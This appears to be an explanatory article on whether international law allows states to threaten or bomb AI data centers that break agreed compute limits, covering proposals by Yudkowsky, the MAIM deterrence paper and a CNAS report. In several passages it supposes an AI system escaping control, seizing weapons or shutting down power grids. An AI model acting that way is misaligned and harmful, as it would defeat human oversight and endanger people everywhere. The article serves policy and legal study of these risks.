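# The Legality and Credibility of Military Force Against AI Projects That Break International Limits

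## Data centers, AI limits and the rules on the use of force

Military force against artificial intelligence (AI) projects is a proposed last resort for enforcing international limits on advanced AI. If diplomacy and sanctions failed to stop a project, states would destroy its data centers. Most people who take the idea seriously believe that a sufficiently capable AI system could end human control of the planet, or human life, wherever it was built. The idea remains hypothetical because states have not agreed on any such limits. Its legality depends mainly on the Charter of the United Nations, which restricts both the use of force and threats to use it. Threats need as much attention as strikes because a successful threat would make bombing unnecessary.

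### What an AI data center contains

A data center is a building full of networked computers. The ones at issue here hold the specialized chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, sorts a site's power use into nested layers. The innermost layer is the graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Servers house the GPUs together with ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips, and switches connect the servers. The outermost layer includes the cooling and power equipment. Epoch AI estimates that this equipment and other overheads add 20–50% to the power that the computers draw.

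Training a model means adjusting the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behavior, which takes an enormous amount of processing power, or "compute". Analysts measure compute either in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips, usually as "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia GPU. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in real training, so a single one would need about 80 years to perform 10^24 operations, and leading models take more than that. Developers therefore run many thousands of chips in parallel. The chips must constantly exchange results, so developers place them close together and connect them with very fast links.

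The resulting sites are huge. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene will cost $32 billion, need a plot larger than 450 soccer fields and have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus, had about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment operating in November 2026. By comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

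Large AI data centers are hard to hide or move. Epoch AI tracks their construction through satellite images and public permits, without access to the sites. Both an inspector trying to learn what a country is training and an air force planner trying to stop the training would start with these buildings.

But this concentration is limited. In late 2025 the 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's database held only about 15% of the chips delivered worldwide. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that the industry is increasingly focused on training across several buildings and campuses. Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus also mix AI work with ordinary cloud computing. An attacker might therefore have to hit several campuses to stop one training run, and some of them would also be serving unrelated customers.

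### What an agreed limit could look like

The most detailed proposal for a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.

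These limits are strict. Two models that anyone could download in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft would allow people to keep using both models but prohibit training new ones at that scale.

The hardware rule supports the training rule because a cluster small enough to escape monitoring is too slow to break the ban quickly. At the speed given above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A site with 100,000 H100s, the size of the Colossus 1 data center in September 2024, would need about seven hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a state that kept its chips could break out of the agreement before others had time to react, and they rely on verification and political will to prevent it.

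Better algorithms would also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that trend continued through four years of open research, a cluster about one-eightieth the size could reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting the research itself. The trend also matters for enforcement by force, because a few hundred chips in an office basement are a much less obvious target than a gigawatt campus.

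No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for one does not yet exist. A state that bombed a data center today for exceeding 10^24 FLOP would be enforcing a limit that no government had accepted. Even with a treaty, some states would probably stay outside it. A project that exceeds internationally agreed limits is noncompliant whether or not its host state accepted them, but that acceptance matters legally because a treaty generally binds only its parties. The draft provides for disrupting ASI projects if milder pressure fails, but whether states can consent to such force in advance is a separate question. Without valid consent, the general law on the use of force applies.

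### The Charter rules

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The core of this rule also binds states as customary law (D'Alessandra, 2026, *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*). The Charter has two exceptions.

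One exception to the ban on force is self-defense. Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may use force, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's main court, said in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that the force must be necessary to deal with the attack and proportionate to it, and that the state must report its measures to the Security Council immediately. Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and possessing a dangerous capability does not count as one either. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* (2026), on American threats against Iran, points out that the United States has nuclear weapons able to reach adversaries anywhere, and nobody treats that alone as grounds for self-defense. Advocates of strikes must therefore argue that a state may act before an attack, and most of that argument is about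 how imminent the attack must be.

The other exception, authorization by the Security Council under Chapter VII, is legally much broader. The Council can act against a "threat to the peace" without waiting for an armed attack, and nothing in the Charter prevents it from treating an AI project as such a threat. It has authorized force in Somalia and Libya, among other places. But a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Because most frontier AI development takes place in China and the United States, the Council is very unlikely to authorize force against the projects that currently matter most, though it could plausibly authorize a strike on a project in a small state without powerful allies.

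The Charter has no third exception for enforcing treaties. A state that bombed a data center to punish a treaty violation would be carrying out an armed reprisal, and the Court noted in 1996 that armed reprisals in peacetime are considered unlawful. The ban on aggression is also a peremptory norm, a rule that no treaty may set aside. According to D'Alessandra, other states therefore must not assist an aggressor or recognize the results as lawful. This would matter to any coalition that needed foreign airfields. Just Security argues that in early 2026 the United Kingdom was legally required to refuse the use of its bases for American strikes on Iran.

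### Starting a war and fighting one

All of these rules belong to *jus ad bellum*, the law on when a state may resort to force. International humanitarian law (IHL), a separate body of law, governs how force may be used once an armed conflict exists. A strike must satisfy both. The Court stated explicitly that force which is proportionate as self-defense must still comply with IHL.

Suppose state A, which has not been attacked and faces no imminent attack, bombs an unoccupied data center in state B that runs B's military targeting software. The strike may well comply with IHL, because A hit a military objective and harmed no civilians, but it is still unlawful under *jus ad bellum* because A had no right to use force. If B had instead invaded A, A would have had the right to use force in self-defense, but IHL would still have prohibited it from bombing a data center that held only hospital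 records.

International humanitarian law would govern even a single raid that its planners described as law enforcement. As D'Alessandra notes, whether an armed conflict exists is a question of fact, whatever either government calls it.

### Would a standing warning be lawful?

The 1996 opinion is also the main authority on threats. The Court held that if using force would be illegal "for whatever reason", threatening to use it is illegal too. One of its examples was a threat meant to make a state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". A threat to bomb a government's largest AI project unless the government shuts it down comes close to that description. The advisory opinion does not bind states, but Kleczkowska (2023), in *Prohibition of Threats of Force*, reports that most commentators share the Court's view.

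*'All Options Are on the Table'* (Cormier and Hood, 2026) sets out when a statement counts as a threat under Article 2(4). A state must promise force, openly or by implication, and communicate the promise to a specific target. The promise must also be credible, but this requires only that the force might follow. Cormier and Hood conclude that most nuclear deterrence policies fall outside the ban on threats because governments address them to the world at large.

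On that reasoning, a government could lawfully announce that it will destroy any data center, anywhere, that trains above a stated limit, even if every strike under the policy would be unlawful. This result is surprising and probably fragile. The Court declined to rule on the policy of deterrence, so the exemption for general warnings rests on how scholars read Article 2(4). Context can also show whom a warning is aimed at when it names no one. Cormier and Hood treat Vladimir Putin's February 2022 warning to "any potential aggressor" as a threat against NATO states, since everyone knew whom he wanted to deter. Very few countries can build a frontier data center, so a warning to all of them would obviously be aimed at two or three. Once one of those countries started building a forbidden site, the warning would be hard to describe as general.

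Nuclear deterrence is an imperfect comparison for a data center warning because it mostly threatens a response to an attack, whereas the warning threatens a response to construction. A closer parallel is from 2016, when the United States flew a nuclear-capable B-52 bomber over South Korea in response to a North Korean nuclear test. Cormier and Hood judge that the flight was a violation, because a test is neither an armed attack nor evidence of an imminent one. Kleczkowska is stricter and would allow a threat only after the legal grounds for force have arisen.

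Calling the warning "enforcement" might not make it lawful. In June 2000, a Surinamese vessel ordered a private company's oil rig to leave waters claimed by both Suriname and Guyana, "or the consequences will be yours", according to Quimbee's *Arbitral Award Between Guyana and Suriname (Guyana v. Suriname)*. Suriname defended the order as law enforcement and, failing that, as a lawful countermeasure. The tribunal rejected both defenses in 2007 and found an unlawful threat of force. International Law Observer calls the tribunal's decision to rule on the Charter at all controversial. Even so, the case is a problem for anyone planning to threaten a private AI company, because the tribunal found that a brief verbal warning to a drilling crew breached the ban on threats of force.

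Lawyers disagree about whether it is legal to threaten an attack that would breach IHL, such as leveling a data center together with the neighborhood around it. Cormier and Hood read the 1996 opinion as making such threats unlawful in wartime. *Threatening to Use Force Illegally*, a forthcoming article, finds no such general prohibition, but argues that parties to the Geneva Conventions would breach their duty to ensure respect for those treaties by threatening a blatant violation.

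### How much states tolerate threats

Governments often issue threats but seldom defend them in legal terms. Kleczkowska compares two cases. NATO threatened to bomb Yugoslavia for months before doing so in 1999. Several members later offered legal arguments for the bombing but none for the threats, and the United States told the Security Council that a credible threat had been "key" to the agreements of October 1998. In 1994, Iraq massed 40,000 to 50,000 soldiers near Kuwait, then backed down after the United States sent at least 36,000 troops. Kleczkowska considers the American deployment an unlawful threat as well, because the Council had not authorized it and Kuwait had not invoked collective self-defense.

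But states still cite the rule when they are the target, and sometimes on behalf of others, as Belarus did for Yugoslavia in 1999. Kleczkowska concludes that the prohibition is "neither fully respected, nor discredited". Later events have not strengthened it. Just Security found in February 2026 that American threats over Iran's nuclear program met every element of an unlawful threat, and the United States and Israel attacked within days. Chatham House's *President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026) counts the threats against Greenland among the signs that states no longer treat international law as decisive.

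A government that issued a warning about data centers would therefore probably face little more than protests. A more serious problem could arise later if the warning succeeded. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it through an unlawful threat of force. According to Just Security, the threatened state must have had no meaningful choice about the terms, and an imbalance of military power is not enough. But a state that accepted limits on AI under threat of bombing could later argue, with some legal support, that the limits had never bound it.

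## Proposals to use force against AI projects since 2023

Between 2023 and 2026, several well-known writers on AI and national security argued that governments should prepare to attack data centers. Their proposals serve four different purposes, though press coverage tends to treat them as one idea. The purposes differ in whether the target has accepted any limit on AI and whether the attacker would also give up the technology.

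A coalition might use force to enforce a treaty against one of the treaty's own parties, which has at least promised to obey the limit. The "Protective Actions" in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, which range from sabotage to strikes, would do this whenever the target was a member. A coalition whose members obey the limit themselves might also use force against states that never joined the treaty and so never promised to obey it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed this in 2023.

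Under mutual deterrence, which needs no treaty, each rival refrains from trying to dominate through AI because it expects the others to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described such an arrangement in 2025. Finally, a state that continues its own AI program might strike a rival to keep it from getting powerful AI first. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, discussed this option in 2026. It has the least in common with law enforcement, because no common rule binds the attacker and the target.

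### The 2023 TIME article

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky replied in TIME magazine that six months was far too short, because superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone. He proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and lower the ceiling on training compute as algorithms improved.

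Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a computing cluster, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a violated moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also called on them to state openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more to them than preventing a full nuclear war, and that the coalition's nuclear-armed members would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

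Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky explained on Twitter that the risk he meant was retaliation by the other side. He said the coalition would use conventional weapons and that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first should stand. But he thought the coalition should go ahead even if the target had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them.

Yudkowsky gave the example of Russia building a large GPU cluster that Britain, the United States and China all believed could kill their populations. He argued that the three countries should announce well in advance what they would do, so that Russia would not expect them to back down. He thought they should do this even if they were wrong about the danger, because a war could start if Russia misjudged their intentions. He also wrote that governments would probably never adopt the policy.

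### The dispute over the article

Some of the most detailed criticism came from people who were also worried about AI but thought extinction much less likely. They saw the policy as nuclear blackmail and doubted it would work. One critic imagined China giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley, and put the chance of American compliance below 1%. American leaders would suspect a bluff and expect more ultimatums if they gave in, so they would probably speed up their AI research and start hiding data centers. When the deadline passed, China would have to back down or risk nuclear war, and the danger from AI would be no smaller. A treaty coalition would face the same problem as soon as one nuclear-armed state refused to join.

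Several critics accepted that the policy could make sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, considers extinction almost certain without it. One who put the risk below 20% called the plan "absolutely insane". But supporters must also believe that the threat or the strike would work. Even someone who puts the risk at 99% has no reason to support a threat that merely drives the project underground.

The critics added that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI could instead spend far more on safety research, impose sanctions, or cut off a holdout's chips and internet access. Defenders of the article agreed that diplomacy and sanctions should come first, and thought it plausible that smaller countries would give in before anyone launched an airstrike.

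Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), where he imagines North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear weapons, building an unmonitored data center with stolen chips. He argues that diplomats should tell North Korea's leaders that they are terrifying the United States and China, and that the data center will be destroyed if they keep it running. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons, because that "wouldn't end well for them", and thinks the coalition should accept the remaining risk.

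This case is much easier than the one the critics had in mind, because the two leading AI powers are on the same side and the target is a small state that would lose any war against them. It offers little guidance if China or the United States is the holdout.

#### Can a treaty coalition police outsiders?

Critics also objected that attacking a state that never signed a treaty is not enforcing that treaty. They gave the example of Uganda building an AI system to find a cure for a local disease and then being bombed under an agreement it had not joined. Defenders compared the proposal to the Biological Weapons Convention, and suggested that a state that stayed outside the convention and flagrantly ignored it might also face military action. This comparison does not provide a legal basis for an attack, though it may fairly predict how frightened governments would behave.

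Yudkowsky largely conceded in 2023 that most agreements, including the one on nuclear non-proliferation, bind only their signatories, and that an alliance declaring its intent to strike outsiders would be doing something "extraordinary". Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent, but Israel acted alone and was not enforcing a treaty.

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* justifies its proposal by arguing that some products endanger people everywhere. Cities and countries can make their own rules about cigarette smoke because people can choose where to live, but an AI system that could kill people on the other side of the planet is a matter for international negotiation. A ban with a gap would fail, because if data centers were legal only in Iceland, developers could build superintelligence there.

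In his essay, Yudkowsky calls the force behind such a ban "lawful", meaning that states use it under rules that people can learn and obey, so that it is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A coalition could publish its limit years ahead, warn the builder repeatedly and bomb only after a final refusal. That strike would meet every condition in the essay, but under the UN Charter it would still be illegal unless it qualified as self-defense or the Security Council had authorized it.

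#### Private violence

Some opponents claimed that the article covertly incited individuals to violence. The accusation became more pressing when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Yudkowsky condemned the attack, but the essay's main argument against private violence is that it cannot work, whatever the attacker's morals.

Yudkowsky argues that if one AI company collapsed, its competitors would buy the chips it would have used, because demand for advanced chips exceeds supply. If a leading researcher died, someone else would make a comparable discovery a few months later. Shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people at risk and would only slightly delay the same outcome. In his view, stopping AI therefore requires a rule that applies everywhere, which only governments acting together can enforce. He also objects to opponents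 who present "bombing datacenters" and "nuking datacenters" as quotations, since neither phrase appears in his TIME article. The article envisaged states protecting a ban that was already working, which is very different from one person attacking one site with a truck bomb while all the others keep running.

One reader replied to the essay that an attacker might hope to frighten executives into changing course, which Yudkowsky's point about replaceable people does not fully answer. Another agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states always provide it. This reader argued that Parliament's war against Charles I drew its legitimacy from rules the king was breaking. Several readers also questioned the essay's claim that nonviolent movements succeed more often, saying that successful violent movements tend to hide what they did.

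The argument that violence against one company is futile is also a problem for proposals that governments use force without a treaty. A state that bombed a single foreign data center, with no ban in force elsewhere, would remove only one of many competitors.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best known of these proposals is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on states' fear of one another rather than on their agreeing to a limit. *Superintelligence Strategy* set out the proposal in March 2025. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI.

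Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state rushing to build superintelligence endangers every country if it loses control of the system, and threatens its rivals' survival if it keeps control. Other governments therefore have a reason to stop the project. The three also assume that these governments have the means, because a large AI project is relatively easy to sabotage. A state that understands this should expect its bid for dominance to fail, and so should not attempt it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes superintelligence in this argument to mean a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important domain. This is slightly narrower than the standard in Scher and colleagues' draft, which covers all cognitive tasks.

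The possible responses escalate in steps. Espionage comes first, since a government has to know what its rival is building. Next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. A government that needed faster results could turn to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems. After that come kinetic strikes, which are physical attacks with weapons such as missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think strikes on data centers would probably be unnecessary, but the possibility of escalating that far is part of the deterrent.

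"Superintelligence Strategy" presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as both a proposal and a description of the position the leading AI powers are already in. Elsewhere, the paper says more cautiously that states are "already approaching" a dynamic like nuclear Mutual Assured Destruction. The cautious version is easier to defend. Rivals can certainly spy on and damage each other's computer systems, but a deterrence regime also requires leaders to expect sabotage and hold back because of it. Whether they would depends on how credible they find the threat.

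The proposal's wording has changed. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post that introduced the paper in March 2025, states under threat "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the paper's current text, they "threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The earlier wording could describe a country that only wanted to win, since every rival's project is a competing one. The current wording replaces the attack with a threat and covers only destabilizing projects.

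MAIM still leaves each government to decide which projects are destabilizing. The US government might consider a company's next training run routine while the Chinese government sees it as a bid for domination. Scher and colleagues' draft at least sets a threshold, 10^24 FLOP, that inspectors could check training runs against.

### The 2026 debate over strikes on China

Stokes is now deputy head of Indo-Pacific research at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes's report *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on August 27, 2026, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans on a wide variety of tasks. This is a lower bar than superintelligence. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and considers what the United States and China might then do.

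None of the report's nine recommendations is to attack China. The closest is for the United States to hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might "intervene to stop China from developing AGI". Stokes also recommends talking with China and allies about AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes on the options for a country that has fallen behind a rival in AI. The country could sabotage its rival's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and Stokes writes that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes then raises military strikes, writing that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." A French account on Developpez.com, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps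 d'envisager*, quotes Stokes's report as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war.

Stokes went further at an online launch event on September 3, saying that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. Stokes compared this to the early nuclear age, when officials learned how the weapons worked and then "work[ed] backwards from the science to the policy implications". The *South China Morning Post*, followed by other outlets, reported that Stokes wanted the government to consider strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before China had built one. Agencies would have to choose targets and weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

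Stokes wanted the government to plan for bombing Chinese data centers but did not recommend bombing them. Much of the coverage missed this distinction. The headline of *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) attributes that instruction to Stokes. *Irrer Vorschlag* ("insane proposal"; WinFuture, 2026) likewise told German readers that Stokes thought the United States should bomb the sites. Wilkins also combined part of Stokes's spoken remarks with the report's passage on bombing, as if both came from the same text.

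The report's own analysis raises a more serious difficulty. Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might fail. If that is right, the benefit of a preventive strike is uncertain while the risk of war is immediate. Stokes also lists loss of control over AI as a danger, but an American system would pose that danger too, so it cannot justify destroying China's data centers while leaving America's running. Finally, either country could bomb the other if it fell behind. When Stokes wrote, the United States was months ahead in the most advanced models, so by the same logic China had the more immediate motive to strike.

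William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Washington nonprofit Project on Government Oversight, said that bombing Chinese data centers over something China might never do with them would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between two nuclear powers.

The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) quoted Hartung at length in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心*. It accused Stokes of using a technology that does not yet exist as a reason to attack civilian infrastructure, and said technological competition does not justify war. It acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but argued that airing such ideas poisons the atmosphere. The report came out just before planned talks on AI between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

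This reaction is also a problem for people who want strikes only as a last resort to enforce a treaty. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, and that nobody should frame the ban as a conflict between national interests. Chinese officials who have read about American plans to bomb their data centers to win a race have good reason to doubt that assurance.

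## Self-defense before an attack and the test of imminence

Almost every strike in these proposals would come before the target had attacked anyone. Without authorization from the Security Council, the attacking states would have to claim self-defense and show that Article 51 of the UN Charter allows them to use force before an attack. Lawyers still disagree about whether it does, and they usually begin with the case of the Caroline, a steamboat that a British force burned in 1837.

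### The Caroline

In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada were camped near the Niagara River, and American sympathizers were using a steamboat, the *Caroline*, to bring them arms. On the night of December 29, Canadian militia under British authority crossed to the American shore, set the boat on fire and let the current carry it over Niagara Falls. Probably one American died, according to *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* (Waxman, 2018).

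The two governments argued about the raid for years. In 1842 Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted this test as law but said the raid had met it. Jennings (1938), in *The Caroline and McLeod Cases*, credits the affair with changing self-defense from a political excuse into a legal doctrine.

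Lawyers now cite Webster's formula to show that a state may act against an attack that is about to happen, but the British raid was meant to weaken an attack already under way. As Waxman points out, drawing on a history by Craig Forcese, the rebels had occupied a piece of Canadian territory and shelled the Canadian mainland weeks before the raid. The case is therefore a weak precedent for destroying something that has not yet harmed anyone.

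### Four readings of Article 51

"Anticipatory self-defense" covers any defensive force used before an armed attack begins. Force is pre-emptive if the attack is imminent and preventive if the danger is further off. Governments often blur this difference, usually by calling preventive force "pre-emption".

On the strictest reading, the words "if an armed attack occurs" mean that a state must wait until an attack has begun. Its defenders include the German lawyer Albrecht Randelzhofer. The International Court of Justice left the question open in *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986 because neither side had raised it. The usual objection is that no state can be expected to wait for a first blow that may destroy its capacity to resist, as stated in a treatise quoted in the legal journal JUSTICE. If the worst fears about superintelligence are correct, this objection is even stronger for AI than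 for nuclear weapons, because there might be no one left to respond.

A more widely accepted reading allows force when an attack is imminent in time. In *A more secure world* (2004), a panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan admitted that Article 51 is worded restrictively but concluded that a threatened state may act if the attack is imminent, no other means would stop it and the response is proportionate. D'Alessandra calls anticipatory self-defense controversial but part of customary law.

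Britain also accepts force against imminent attacks, as the Attorney General explained in January 2017 in Jeremy Wright's *Attorney General's speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*. Wright endorsed five factors for judging whether an attack by a non-state group, such as a terrorist organization, is imminent:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
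- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
- the likely scale of the attack and the harm it would cause
- whether there will be other chances to act effectively with less collateral harm.

The US State Department had publicly endorsed the same list in 2016. But Wright rejected using force "to prevent a threat from materialising in the first place".

The last factor allows a looser reading, on which an attack counts as imminent if waiting longer would remove the last chance to stop it, even if the attack itself is years away. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"—Part II* criticizes Wright for leaving it unclear whether the attack must be imminent or the need to act must be immediate. This ambiguity is crucial for AI because advocates of strikes believe that governments must act soon against a danger whose date is unknown.

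Support for the "last window of opportunity" test comes mostly from cases involving terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* explains that waiting for such an attack to take shape could be catastrophic. International lawyers Michael Schmitt and Nicholas Tsagourias invoked the test to defend Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025. Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) replies that the test is not the law and should not become it.

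Even under this test, a state would have to show that its adversary had irrevocably committed itself to attacking once it had the weapon, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a German international law blog. The strike must also be the last feasible opportunity to prevent the attack, with no peaceful alternative left.

The broadest reading would allow force against a grave future danger. The Bush administration adopted it in September 2002 in *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the National Security Strategy. The administration argued that hostile states could hide weapons of mass destruction and use them without warning, so the old signs of an imminent attack would come too late. The greater the threat, it wrote, the stronger the case for acting first, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the attack. The Brookings Institution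 (2002) observed that the administration was stretching "preemption" to cover preventive war.

This reading has some defenders outside government. A Hoover Institution critique of the UN panel argues that the gravity and probability of a threat matter more to governments than its imminence, and that no responsible policymaker would do nothing while a terrorist group planned a nuclear strike. But most international lawyers find preventive self-defense "legally untenable", Marko Milanovic says in Reader Supported News' *Israel's Attacks on Iran Amount to Crime of Aggression, Legal Scholars Say*. Annan warned the General Assembly in 2003 that letting states act this way on their own judgment challenged the principles behind the postwar peace, according to *When is it right to fight?* The UN panel preferred to send such cases to the Security Council. It urged the Council to consider early action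 against "urgent but non-imminent" threats, the Los Angeles Times reports in *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*.

### Necessity and proportionality

On every reading, the force must also be necessary and proportionate. It is necessary only if no milder measure would stop the attack. D'Alessandra describes proportionate force as no more than the threat strictly requires. A state that could end the danger by destroying one building could therefore not lawfully destroy its opponent's army also.

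Lawyers disagree about how necessity relates to imminence. Wright treats imminence as part of necessity and asks only whether action is necessary now. Oakley (2020), a US Army lawyer, argues that necessity matters most and that imminence is important but not decisive. On Oakley's view, a government could not dismiss the case for striking an AI project merely because the danger was some years away. It would have to consider what else could be done in those years.

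### The argument for a strike

A government that wanted to justify bombing a noncompliant AI project as self-defense would have to establish five premises:

1. Building the system amounts to an armed attack or will lead to one.
2. The attack is attributable to a state or to some other actor against which self-defense is allowed.
3. The attack is imminent.
4. Nothing short of force would stop it.
5. The force is proportionate.

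The argument fails if any one of them is false. Exceeding an agreed limit does not prove any of them, though it may be evidence that the project is dangerous or that its owners will not listen.

### Accidents and armed attacks

Because training a model is not an armed attack, a government claiming self-defense would have to show that one will follow. A state that plans to use the finished system to disarm or conquer its neighbor is planning an ordinary attack with a new weapon. Many supporters of a ban, however, worry more that developers will lose control of a system that nobody meant to be hostile.

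Whether an unintended event can be an armed attack is disputed. On one view, intention is irrelevant, so a state whose automated air defenses fired missiles at a neighbor by mistake would have used force against it, whether a person or a computer made the error. The International Court of Justice seemed to give intention more weight in 2003, in a case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms. It noted that nobody had shown that a mine was laid with the specific aim of harming American ships.

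But even if intention is irrelevant, an attack still requires somebody to have used force. In 1986 the Chernobyl accident spread radioactive fallout across Europe, and the affected countries did not treat it as a Soviet attack. A disaster caused by a badly designed civilian AI system would be more like Chernobyl than like a misfired missile. A system that seized weapons or shut down power grids in pursuit of a goal its developers never intended is harder to classify, because it could do as much damage as a war without any state having decided to inflict it.

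### Attribution

A state is responsible for what its own armed forces and agencies do. It is generally not responsible for a private company's conduct unless it directs or controls that conduct, and regulating or subsidizing the company is not enough. The second premise is therefore much easier to establish for a government laboratory than for a startup.

Many states now accept that they may also defend themselves against non-state groups, as Wright notes. Those groups consist of people who plan attacks. An AI system that has escaped everyone's control is not a legal person, so treating it as the attacker would be a new step. That step might be reasonable, because few governments would accept that they could not respond to a system destroying their country's infrastructure just because it had no owner. The argument is much weaker before the system exists, when the only people a strike could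 target are the developers.

### Training runs and massed troops

In the 2002 strategy, the traditional sign of an imminent attack is a visible mobilization of armies, navies and air forces. Like a mobilization, a large training run is expensive and needs long preparation, and satellites can photograph the site. But an army on a border has few uses other than attack, while the chips used for a training run could also train a medical model or run a cloud service. The army can also attack as soon as it is ordered to, whereas a newly trained model usually has to be tested and connected to other systems first, and its owner can stop at either stage.

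Even massed troops are ambiguous evidence. The Iraqi soldiers who gathered near Kuwait in 1994 backed down.

Supporters of strikes can reply that a sufficiently capable system might act against people as soon as it existed, perhaps during training. There would then be no later order for a spy to intercept or a leader to cancel. An article in JUSTICE similarly argues that the threat from Iran was already imminent because Israel could reasonably expect Iran to fire a nuclear missile as soon as it had produced one. It bases this expectation on Iran's use of ballistic missiles and its leaders' statements. A government would need similarly strong evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, and informed people currently disagree enormously about this, as the dispute over Yudkowsky's article showed.

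### A last window without a date

The last-window test seems designed for this situation, but it works only if someone can tell when the window will close. A government can sometimes predict when it will lose the ability to stop a project, for example if the developer is about to copy a finished model to servers in ten countries or move its chips into a tunnel. Predicting when a system will become dangerous is much harder.

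Some models already in public use took more compute to train than the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows. A limit that low is sensible in a treaty because it leaves a margin for error, but the margin also makes crossing the limit weak evidence that an attack is coming.

If nobody knows when the danger begins, a government could treat every month as possibly its last chance, and the test would permit a strike at any time. If other states instead demanded proof that this month was the last chance, nobody could supply it, and the test would never permit a strike.

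Knowing when a strike would stop working is not much help in judging imminence, because it does not show that anyone is going to attack. If a state moved its data centers underground because it feared an air raid, this reasoning would give its rivals a right to bomb the sites before it finished digging. Requiring an irrevocable commitment to attack prevents this result, but it also rules out self-defense against every project whose owners have no wish to attack anyone.

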